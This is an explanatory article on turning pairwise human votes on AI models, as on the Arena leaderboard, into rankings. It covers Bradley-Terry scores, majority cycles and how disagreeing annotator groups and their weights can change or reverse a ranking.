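# Ranking AI models from pairwise human votes when groups of annotators disagree

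## What pairwise votes record and how they become a ranking

In pairwise voting, people read two AI models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Researchers use this method mostly for large language models, and mostly on tasks without an answer key, such as writing a condolence letter. They collect votes from many people on many pairs of models and combine the votes into a ranking.

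The people who vote, called annotators, may be volunteers on a public website, paid crowdworkers or experts in a subject. They often want different things from an answer, such as brevity or thoroughness, and a programmer and a novelist may judge the same reply by very different standards. When annotators with different preferences vote together, the final ranking depends on who voted and how the method combined the votes, as well as on the models.

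The largest public site for these votes is Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later called LMArena and, according to its own history, became a company in 2025. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method, reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. By mid-2026 the site had over 82 million votes and more than 10 million visitors a month, according to its chief executive (Angelopoulos, *$100M in eight months*). On 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard ranked 427 models from 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), and labs and other companies pay Arena for detailed analyses of how its users judge models.

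### One vote on Arena

A visitor to Arena types a prompt on any subject. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting, and the names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible don't affect the ranking. The site picks a new pair of models for the next prompt.

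Visitors don't have to pick a winner. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the period studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the page had four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and both are bad. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties are associated with very easy or very objective prompts, and not with closely rated models. For example, a strong model and a weak one will both name the capital of France, so a tie on that prompt doesn't show that they are about equally strong.

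Annotators who vote "both are bad" are applying an absolute standard. Chen and colleagues describe an annotator as rejecting both answers when even the better one falls below his or her threshold for acceptable quality, and otherwise picking the better one. Across 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same annotators grew harsher over time, so changes in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise. However, the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that name a winner) showed no trend in 2024. A pairwise vote is therefore a fairly reliable comparison but a poor measure of how good either answer was. It also doesn't record how much better the winner seemed.

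Arena leaves some votes out of its ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it thins out prompts that recur very often, which removes around 10% of votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, and drops annotators whose voting looks statistically anomalous. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it converts into two-model battles. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier turns of the chat, so Arena corrects for both biases when it computes the scores. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to appear on the leaderboard, according to the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

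### Win rates and margins

Suppose two groups of annotators, people under 40 and people aged 40 and over, compare three hypothetical models, A, B and C. Each group casts 100 votes on each pair of models, with no ties.

| Pair | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80–20 | 40–60 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| A against C | 65–35 | 25–75 |

A win rate is the share of decisive votes that a model wins, either against one opponent or averaged over opponents. Among people under 40, A's win rate is 80% against B and 65% against C, which averages to 72.5%.

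The margin holds the same information on a scale centred on zero. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, write $w_{ij}$ for the number of votes that prefer model $i$ to model $j$, and define the margin of $i$ over $j$ as

$$M_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - w_{ji}}{w_{ij} + w_{ji}},$$

with a margin of 0 for two models that never met. It runs from −1, when $i$ loses every vote, to 1, when $i$ wins every vote, and the win rate is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}M_{ij}$. A's 80 votes to B's 20 give a margin of (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. The same arithmetic on the other pairs fills in the margin matrix for people under 40, in which each cell holds the row model's margin over the column model:

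| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

The lower half mirrors the upper half with the signs reversed, because each vote for A over B counts equally against B. For people aged 40 and over, the margins are −0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and −0.5 for A over C.

The analyst must decide whether to include ties in the denominator. With 50 ties added to the 80–20 result, the margin stays at 0.6 if they are left out, as in the formula above, but falls to 0.4 if they are included. Either choice leaves the sign of the margin unchanged, so it cannot change which of two models beats the other, but it can change which of two wins has the larger margin.

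### From votes to scores

A margin matrix for 427 models covers 90,951 pairs, and a model that Arena retired in 2023 never met one released in 2026. Arena therefore gives each model a single score, using a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $\xi_i$ is the score of model $i$, the probability that it beats model $j$ is

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}.$$

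When two models have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of winning a vote, and the higher-scored model's probability rises towards 1 as the gap widens. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. Chiang and colleagues therefore fix one model's score at zero and measure the others relative to it.

The scores come from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values under which the votes people actually cast were most probable. A computer searches for the scores that maximise

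$$\sum_{t} \frac{1}{P(\text{pair}_t)} \, \log \Pr(\text{winner}_t \text{ beats } \text{loser}_t),$$

where the sum runs over all votes and $P(\text{pair}_t)$ is the chance that the site showed that particular pair. The fraction in front undoes uneven sampling: if A meets B ten times as often as A meets C, each vote between A and B counts a tenth as much. This is the basis for Arena's statement that its scores stay unbiased however it samples the models. But the weights concern pairs of models and leave the mix of annotators as it is. A group that casts 70% of the votes on every pair has 70% of the weight in the fit.

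In the invented votes, the fit preserves each model's total wins but not the results for each pair. When every pair has the same number of votes, the maximum-likelihood scores predict each model's actual number of wins. Among people under 40, A won 145 of its 200 votes, B won 80 and C won 75. The fitted scores reproduce those totals exactly, but they predict that A beats B 71.8% of the time (80% observed), A beats C 73.2% (65% observed) and B beats C 51.8% (60% observed). Because the fit ranks B above C, it must predict that A does better against C than against B, whereas these annotators chose A more often against B.

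Arena publishes the scores on the scale of Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, where a gap of $d$ points corresponds to a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A model rated 2 points above another should win about 50.3% of the time, and a model rated 100 points above should win about 64% of the time. On the November 2026 text leaderboard, Arena put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, which implies that Carbon would beat Argon about 51% of the time. Carbon would beat the fifteenth-place model, which had 1,493 points, about 55% of the time. These win rates can differ from the raw share of votes because Arena's fit can include extra terms. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes Arena's published code, which has an option called "style control" that adjusts for features such as the length and formatting of an answer.

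The site first used Elo, which adjusted two models' ratings after each vote, so the order of the votes affected the results. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research group then running the site, switched to the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) cites more stable ratings and more precise confidence intervals as the reasons.

A confidence interval is the range of scores compatible with the votes so far. In early September 2026, the top two models on the text leaderboard scored 1,507 ± 5 (27,189 votes) and 1,505 ± 4 (72,099 votes). 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, treated the gap as within the margin of error. For this reason, Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst as one plus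 the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Two models with overlapping spreads count as tied.

### The two assumptions behind a single score

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each model one number and has no term for the voter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main conceptual flaw in Arena's approach, because it treats all votes as coming from one generic person.

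Because each model gets a single score, the fit cannot represent a model that does better or worse against a particular rival than their two scores predict. This is why the fit above missed the votes of people under 40. An analyst can look for this failure in the margin matrix.

The assumption that there is only one kind of voter is harder to check. Haghtalab and colleagues construct two electorates that choose among six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal factions with ten different orders, all of which put *f* fourth. The two electorates produce identical results for every pair of models, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same for both, with *a* first and *f* last. If people try only the top three models in that ranking, everyone in the second electorate will find at least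 one of their own top three, but 40% of the first will find only the three models they like least. Telling the two electorates apart requires some record of who cast which votes, because their pairwise totals are the same.

### Condorcet winners and cycles

Several terms from the theory of voting describe pairwise results without assuming that a single score exists.

- A group is a set of annotators that an analyst studies separately, such as the people under 40.
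- The pooled result treats the votes of all groups as one body of votes. In the invented example A beats B by 120 votes to 80 in the pooled result, although the older group prefers B.
- A Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, is a model that beats every other model by a majority in head-to-head votes. A is the Condorcet winner among people under 40, and B is the Condorcet winner among people of 40 and over.
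- A majority cycle occurs when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a majority of votes. Khalaf and colleagues give the example of an imaginary Spanish-speaking group in which each of the three wins has a margin of 0.6, or a win rate of 80%.
- The top cycle, also known as the Smith set, is the smallest set of models each of which beats every model outside the set. For that Spanish-speaking group it contains all three models, and a fourth model that lost to all of them would stay outside.

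When a Condorcet winner exists, the top cycle contains only that model. No set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's. The 80% win rates show that a cycle can occur without near-ties. A cycle also does not require confused voters, because a different majority can decide each pair.

### Disagreement, inconsistency and chance

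Suppose model A beats model B by 60 votes to 40. The annotators may disagree, with six in ten consistently preferring A and the other four consistently preferring B. Or they may all be alike but inconsistent, each picking A six times out of ten. The two models may also be equally popular, and the split due to chance. If the true win rate is 50%, 100 votes will produce a result at least as lopsided as 60–40, in either direction, about one time in eighteen.

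Collecting more votes reduces the role of luck. With 10,000 votes on the pair, a 60% share would be almost impossible if the true win rate were 50%. But if each person votes only once and the votes have no group labels, no number of votes can show whether people disagree with each other or individuals waver between the models, because both lead to the same 60% share. The Bradley-Terry formula fits both cases equally well. To tell them apart, an analyst needs repeated votes from the same people or votes labelled by group. If 80% of people under 40 choose A and only 40% of older people do, as in the invented example, individual wavering alone cannot explain the gap.

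The same distinction applies to cycles. One person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent, or at least has preferences that no ranking can describe. But majority votes can form the same cycle even when each voter has a consistent ranking. On Arena the two cases are hard to tell apart because visitors write their own prompts, and someone who picks A for a poem and B for a spreadsheet formula isn't being inconsistent. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this by assuming that each user is consistent and treating differences in task as part of the differences between users.

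Analysts can partly follow individual voters through Arena's public vote log, which includes a scrambled identifier derived from the voter's network address. Chen and colleagues tracked 24,508 of these identifiers for at least a month each. However, a household or office can share one address, and one person can use several. The log also records the language of each prompt, but not the age, occupation or expertise of the person who wrote it.

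## How combining groups can produce a majority cycle

Suppose annotators fall into three groups, and everyone within a group ranks models A, B and C in the same order. The Marquis de Condorcet published this case in 1785.

| Group's share of the votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | A | B | C |
| $p_2$ | B | C | A |
| $p_3$ | C | A | B |

Every annotator here is consistent, but the pooled votes can still form a cycle. Only the second group prefers B to A, so A's share of the votes against B is $1 - p_2$. Similarly, B's share against C is $1 - p_3$ and C's share against A is $1 - p_1$. All three shares exceed one half whenever each group makes up less than half of the pool. Three equal groups produce three majorities of 66.7%. Groups of 45%, 30% and 25% also produce a cycle, in which A beats B with 70%, B beats C with 75% and C beats A with 55%.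 If one group makes up more than half of the pool, the pooled ranking matches that group's ranking.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gets the same two-thirds majorities from three people who each give every answer a numerical score. Each person's scores rank the answers in a clear order, but a vote records only which of two answers that person scored higher, and the majority votes form a cycle.

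Consistent voters can't make such a cycle much stronger. A person with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of the three wins in a cycle, so if the same people judge every pair, the three winning shares add up to at most 200% and cannot all exceed 66.7%. The limit is higher with more models. MacIver (2017) points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that ruling out cycles among $N$ options requires a majority threshold of $1 - 1/N$. For example, ten models can form a cycle in which each beats the next with 90% of the votes.

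### A cycle from two groups

Two groups that are each unanimous cannot produce a cycle, because the larger group wins every pair. Two groups can produce one if their members disagree among themselves. In the invented votes of people under 40 and people aged 40 and over, the pooled results are 120–80 for A over B, 120–80 for B over C and 110–90 for C over A. Neither age group has a cycle on its own. However, the Bradley-Terry model fits neither group's votes exactly, so a reader might attribute the cycle to that misfit.

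A second invented example rules out this explanation. Group 1 casts 40% of the votes on every pair and group 2 casts 60%, and the Bradley-Terry model describes each group perfectly. In group 1, A beats B with 95% of the votes, or odds of 19 to 1, and B beats C by the same odds. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies odds along a chain, so A beats C by 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, or 99.7% of the votes. Group 2 ranks the models in reverse, but its votes are more evenly split. C beats B and B beats A by 3 to 1 each, so C beats A by 9 to 1, or 90% of the votes.

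| Result | Group 1 (40% of votes) | Group 2 (60% of votes) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share against B | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| B's share against C | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| C's share against A | 0.3% | 90% | 54.1% |

Each pooled figure is a weighted average, such as 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 25% = 53%. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking agrees with all three pooled majorities, even though a separate set of scores fits each group exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods that fit a single score usually treat conflicting votes as noisy observations of one shared judgement. Under that assumption, more votes would remove the cycle, but here more votes from the same two groups in the same proportions would only confirm it.

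The cycle arises from combining a nearly unanimous minority with a more divided majority. Suppose 100 annotators each judge all three pairs. In group 1, which has 40 people, 38 prefer A to B, 38 prefer B to C, and almost 40 prefer A to C. The group is already so close to unanimous on the first two pairs that the wider gap between A and C gains A only about two more votes. In group 2, which has 60 people, 15 prefer A to B, 15 prefer B to C, and only six prefer A to C. Across both groups, A therefore beats B with 53 votes and B beats C with 53, but C beats A with about 54.

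None of this requires people to waver. The same percentages can arise from 100 people with fixed rankings, in roughly these proportions:

| Ranking | Share of all annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 37.2% |
| C, B, A | 31.2% |
| B, C, A | 12.5% |
| C, A, B | 10.5% |
| A, C, B | 5.4% |
| B, A, C | 3.4% |

The two largest blocs of annotators hold opposite rankings, and neither has a majority, so the smaller blocs decide which model wins each pair. A different combination of the smaller blocs decides each pair.

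### How the group weights open and close the cycle

Nobody in the example has to change a vote for the cycle to disappear. It's enough to change the group weights, the proportions in which the two groups count. Khalaf and colleagues write the pooled margin matrix as a weighted average of the groups' matrices. If $w$ is the weight of group 1,

$$M(w) = w\,M^{(1)} + (1 - w)\,M^{(2)}.$$

The margin of A over B is 0.9 in group 1 and −0.5 in group 2, so the pooled margin is $0.9w - 0.5(1-w)$, where $w$ is group 1's weight. A therefore beats B when $w$ is above 35.7%. B beats C above the same weight because the margins are the same. The margin of A over C is 0.994 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 2, so C beats A when $w$ is below 44.6%. The cycle exists only when $w$ is between 35.7% and 44.6%.

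| Weight of group 1 | A against B | B against C | C against A | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 63.1% | C, B, A |
| 35% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 58.6% | C, B, A |
| 40% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | Cycle |
| 45% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 49.6% | A, B, C |
| 50% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 45.1% | A, B, C |

At a weight of 35%, C ranks first and A last, and at 45% the order is reversed. An organisation that recruited a few more annotators from group 1 could reverse the ranking without learning anything new about the models.

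For the pool to move from one ranking to its opposite, the majority on all three pairs must change. Here the majorities on A–B and B–C both change at 35.7%, well before the majority on A–C does, so the majorities form a cycle at the weights in between. Opposed groups don't always produce a cycle. If the majority on A–C changed at a weight between the weights at which the other two change, the pool would instead pass through intermediate rankings, such as C, A, B.

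The width of the range depends on how unequally divided the groups are. When margins follow the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of $x$ for A over B and $y$ for B over C imply a margin of

$$\frac{x + y}{1 + xy}$$

for A over C. Margins of 0.9 therefore combine to 0.994, which is hardly an increase, while margins of 0.5 combine to 0.8. Suppose the first group has margin $a$ on both neighbouring pairs, and the second group has a smaller margin $b$ in the opposite direction. The range of weights that produces a cycle then has width

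$$\frac{ab\,(a - b)}{(a + b)(1 + ab)}.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, the range is 8.9 percentage points wide. If the two groups are equally divided, $a$ equals $b$ and there is no such range, because all three majorities change at a weight of 50%. The width is always below 12.5 points, and it approaches that limit when one group is almost unanimous and the other splits two to one. A cycle in this design therefore requires a fairly specific mix of annotators, but the mix need not look unusual.

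### Inconsistent people and conflicting criteria

Group differences are one possible source of a cycle, and inconsistent choices by individual annotators are another. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) analyses listeners' judgements of how human various sounds seem, and separates differences between listeners from inconsistency within a single listener's choices.

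One person's choices can form a cycle when different qualities matter in different comparisons, as the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains. An annotator might choose A over B because A is more accurate, B over C because B is friendlier, and C over A because C is shorter.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows such a conflict among criteria without any human voters. It measures the accuracy, time and output length of older language models answering formal-logic questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Higher accuracy, lower time and shorter output are better.

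| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. If a person always chose the model that was better on two of the three criteria, their preferences would form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of models and measurements, so the count shows that cycles are easy to find but doesn't measure the share of comparisons that produce one.

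Individual people seem to choose in cycles fairly rarely. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, an experiment on choices between health outcomes, 6.1% of subjects chose in a cycle in one series of three comparisons and 8.1% in another. Someone choosing at random would do so 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. AI systems that judge answers in place of people also choose in cycles. In tests on long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

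Some apparent cycles in an individual's preferences are combinations of consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes repeatedly asking one language model to choose between the same items. The model's choices follow different rankings on different occasions, and adding them together produces a cycle, as combining different voters' rankings does in Condorcet's example. *Extracting preference relations from data* similarly notes that inconsistent preferences may be rarer in people than they first appear.

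The 200% limit can help to tell these cases apart. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of decision-making after brain damage, uses it in the form

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1,$$

where $P_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$. For up to five options, a person whose choices satisfy every such inequality could simply be switching between consistent rankings. The same check works for a population. In the two-group example, the three winning shares add up to about 160%, so consistent voters can explain them. Khalaf and colleagues' imaginary Spanish-speaking group has three wins of 80%, which add up to 240%. If the same people judged every pair once, at least 40% of them must have voted in a cycle themselves.

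If one group's votes form a cycle, the pooled votes can form one too. Khalaf and colleagues combine the cyclic Spanish-speaking group with an English-speaking group that ranks A first, B second and C third, with a margin of 0.6 on every pair. The pooled votes form a cycle whenever the Spanish-speaking group has more than half the weight.

Differences between tasks can produce a cycle just as differences between groups can. Suppose all annotators rank the models A, B, C for programming; B, C, A for poetry; and C, A, B for travel advice. If each task accounts for a third of the prompts, the pooled votes are the same as those of Condorcet's three groups. Splitting the votes by task would remove this cycle, but splitting them by age or language would not, because everyone agrees. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026)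 allow for cycles from either source by estimating a separate margin matrix for each context, which can be a task, a prompt, a language or a group of users.

### Different groups judging different pairs

The pooled results so far assume that each group's share of the votes is the same for every pair of models. If the shares vary between pairs, a cycle can appear even though the whole population has a clear ranking.

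Suppose group 1 makes up 60% of the population in the two-group example. If everyone judged every pair, A would beat B with 67% of the vote, B would beat C with 67%, and A would beat C with 64%. Now suppose only 30% of the votes on A against C come from group 1, while the other two pairs keep the 60–40 mix. C then beats A with 63%, and the votes form a cycle. The 200% limit no longer applies, because different people judge different pairs. If only group 1 judged A against B and B against C, and only group 2 judged A against C, the winning shares would be 95%, 95% and 90%.

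Medical researchers face this problem when they compare two drugs through separate trials against a third. According to *The hazards of using hazard ratios from proportional hazard models*, such a comparison requires that any patient traits that change the drugs' effects be balanced between the trials. The equivalent condition for AI models is that traits affecting people's preferences be balanced between pairs of models.

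Random pairing helps to meet this condition. Because Arena picks the models, pairs sampled in the same way at the same time should be judged by similar mixes of people. This is less likely over longer periods. Chen and colleagues note that Arena changes how often it shows each model as models arrive and retire. The mix of voters changes too. A pair compared mostly in 2023 may therefore have been judged by a different mix of people than a pair compared mostly in 2024.

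Chen and colleagues found a flat share of decisive votes for stronger models in 2024, which suggests that changes in who votes matter less than they might. If such changes had steadily reduced the stronger models' wins, that share should have fallen. However, the result is an average over many pairs, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

### When scores can represent the majorities

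Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, establish exactly when scores can represent a set of majority preferences. They study the training of language models, where developers often fit a scoring function to people's choices between answers, but the mathematics also applies to scores for whole models. The only requirement is that whenever a majority prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher score. The scores need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula or predict the size of any majority.

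If no pair is tied, scores that place each model above every model it beats by majority vote exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. A cycle rules such scores out. Without a cycle, at least one model is unbeaten. If every model lost to some other, an analyst could keep moving from each model to one that beats it and would eventually return to a model already visited, which would be a cycle. The analyst can therefore give the unbeaten model the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

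Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three models. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. So an analyst only has to check sets of three models, although a leaderboard with 427 models has about 12.9 million of them.

### How likely cycles are in theory

Three options can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of voters holding each ranking, and about 6% of the resulting populations had a majority cycle.

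A more common assumption in voting theory is the "impartial culture", in which each voter independently receives one of the rankings with equal probability. With three voters and three options, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, it approaches

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 8.8\%.$$

The first term is the chance of a cycle if a fair coin toss decided each of the three pairs. The second term lowers that chance because each voter has a consistent ranking, so a voter who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

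More options make cycles more likely. In one simulation of the impartial culture with 25 voters, the chance that no option beat all the others rose from 8.4% with three options to 47.5% with ten. Liu and colleagues prove that, for $n$ options and at least three voters, the chance of at least one cycle somewhere among the options is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. It therefore approaches certainty as $n$ grows.

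This result extends to the Luce model, under which some options are more popular than others. Each option has a positive weight. A voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. Cycles still become almost certain as the number of options $n$ grows, provided the weights stay within fixed limits. The chance that some option beats all the others falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three voters and closer to $1/n$ with a large panel.

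Cycles are less of a concern for a leaderboard than these theorems suggest. Liu and colleagues consider answers to a prompt, and a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of those, whereas a leaderboard ranks a fixed list of models. A cycle on a leaderboard may also involve only models near the bottom. In the Luce model, with unequal weights and a fixed list of models, cycles come from small panels, and more voters would remove them. For example, suppose Group 2 of the invented example is a Luce population with weights of 9 for C, 3 for B and 1 for A. Three people drawn at random from it would form a cycle about 0.8% of the time. Among thousands of them, a cycle would be extremely unlikely, because the population as a whole ranks the models C, B, A by wide majorities.

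Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the impartial culture is even further from real voters. It assumes that no option is better than any other and that people's preferences have nothing in common. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman treat it as a worst case in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. People judging AI models usually share some standards, such as preferring correct answers to wrong ones, and a model that nearly everyone prefers will not be part of a cycle.

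Even when people disagree, their preferences may follow a pattern that prevents majority cycles. Gordienko and colleagues examine one such pattern, called single-peaked preferences. Suppose the models can be lined up from briefest to most detailed, and each person has an ideal level of detail and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. Majority votes then cannot form a cycle. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measurements in Gordienko and colleagues' benchmark data, the rankings produced by different measurements fit this pattern in every subject. Those rankings came from measurements such as speed and accuracy, and human voters' preferences may fit the pattern more or less often.

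With three models, preferences are single-peaked if there is one model that nobody ranks last. Condorcet's example does not meet this condition because every model is ranked last by someone. In the two-group example, the main rankings (A, B, C and C, B, A) meet it because both put B in the middle, but about 16% of annotators rank B last. Without those annotators, the pooled votes could not form a cycle. Simulations in which voters prefer candidates close to their own position also produce few cycles. In one set of simulations with three candidates, the frequency of cycles fell from 5% with 100 voters to 0.06% with 10,000.

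The theoretical percentages also depend on an exact balance that real populations are unlikely to have. Under the impartial culture, every pair is tied in the population as a whole, so chance decides each majority however many people vote. List and Goodin (2001), in *An Implication of the k-option Condorcet jury mechanism*, show that when a population choosing among three options departs systematically from that balance, even slightly, the chance of a cycle usually goes to zero as the number of voters grows, but in some populations it goes to one. In the two-group example, adding voters makes a cycle less and less likely if group 1 has half the weight, but almost certain if it has 40%.

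## Collecting votes by group and estimating each group's results

An organisation needs to decide whom its ranking should represent before it recruits annotators, because the mix of annotators can determine the result.

### Naming the population

The target population could be all adults in a country, the users of one product, or doctors who might use AI at work. The same votes can support a different ranking for each. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how much of the web AI has written. It also has to choose a target population when weighting its sample of pages, and notes that this choice determines which question the estimate answers.

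The organisation must also choose whether to give equal weight to each person or to each vote. If each vote has equal weight, someone who votes 200 times on a public site has 200 times the influence of someone who votes once. To weight people equally, an analyst can divide the weight of each vote by the number of votes its voter cast.

A ranking also applies only to a particular mix of prompts and pairs of models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines its target as the Bradley-Terry scores that fit best for a fixed mix of prompts, with every pair of models counting equally. This definition still makes sense when no set of scores fits the votes exactly. If an organisation doesn't set how much each pair counts, the best-fitting scores depend partly on which models people saw.

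### Choosing the groups

Censuses count demographic traits such as age, so an analyst who groups annotators by these traits can later weight the groups to match a population. Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, uses demographic groups in its HUMAINE evaluation. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe 22 groups, each defined by country (Britain or the United States) and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation. They recruited similar numbers for each group so that small minorities would have enough votes to analyse. The raw pooled result therefore over-represents those minorities, and the analyst has to correct it with weights. Demographic groups can also hide disagreement among their members, since a group such as people over 55 includes both programmers and people who have never written code.

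Recording language takes no extra work, since every prompt is written in one. In the Arena votes from April to July 2025 that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, it was the only trait available for grouping annotators. However, grouping by the language of the prompt mixes differences between people with differences between prompts. If a model loses in Polish, Polish speakers may want something different from an answer, they may ask about different subjects, or the model may write poor Polish. An organisation could separate these explanations by giving bilingual annotators the same prompts in both languages. If the same people favour the model in English and reject it in Polish, the language of the answers explains the loss better than the tastes of Polish speakers do.

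Expertise matters when most people can't see what is wrong with an answer. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding question with three answers. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A to B, while general-purpose judges prefer B to A. The general-purpose judges' votes should count if the ranking is about what users like, but probably shouldn't count at all if it is about which code works.

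Grouping votes by task helps readers who want a model for one kind of work. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) divides Arena votes by language and by ten task categories, such as maths and creative writing. A prompt can fall into several categories, so the task groups overlap and their results are not independent.

An analyst can also infer groups from the votes, by finding people who make similar choices. This can reveal divisions that no questionnaire covered. Haghtalab and colleagues model each user as having an unobserved type, without naming any groups. Both approaches need several votes from each person, because a single vote gives almost no information about a person's type.

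Even active users may not vote often enough for their individual rankings to be reliable. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 active Arena users and compared it with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. But 57% of the users had rankings that were statistically indistinguishable from a random order, which sparse votes would produce even if everyone agreed. Elo ratings for the same users gave an average correlation of 0.43, so the apparent disagreement depended heavily on the method.

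It's safer to choose the groups before looking at the votes. Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings for 388 groups. If all 388 had identical preferences, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 19 as different.

### Giving every group comparable match-ups

If the mix of groups voting varies from pair to pair, the pooled votes can form a cycle that doesn't exist in the population. The simplest protection is to draw pairs at random, with the same probabilities in every group. Arena's random pairing comes close to this over short periods.

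HUMAINE ran a separate tournament for each of its 22 groups. An algorithm chose the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict from that group's earlier votes. This saves votes, because another win for a model that nearly always wins adds little information. However, groups with different preferences then judge different pairs, and when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit exactly, the choice of pairs alone can change a group's ranking.

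In the invented votes of people under 40, the fitted order of B and C depends on how often the group compared them, even when its preferences stay the same. With 100 votes on each pair, the fitted scores put B just above C, although C did better than B against A. If the group had judged B against C only ten times, with the same 60–40 split, the fit would rely almost entirely on how B and C did against A, and it would predict that C beats B 63% of the time.

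Weighting the votes so that each pair counts equally, as Arena does, restores the original order. But an estimate based on ten votes remains just as imprecise, so a study that needs the margin for every pair should set a minimum number of votes per pair.

Groups could also differ in the prompts they write. HUMAINE sent each message to both models at once, but participants chose their own topics, so different groups could choose different ones. Giving every group the same prompts would remove that difference, but people would then be judging answers to questions they might never ask.

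### Keeping annotator identifiers

An identifier only has to link one person's votes, so it can be a random code. The Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues used had no identifiers, so they treated every vote as coming from a separate user. They acknowledge that they could not distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within a person.

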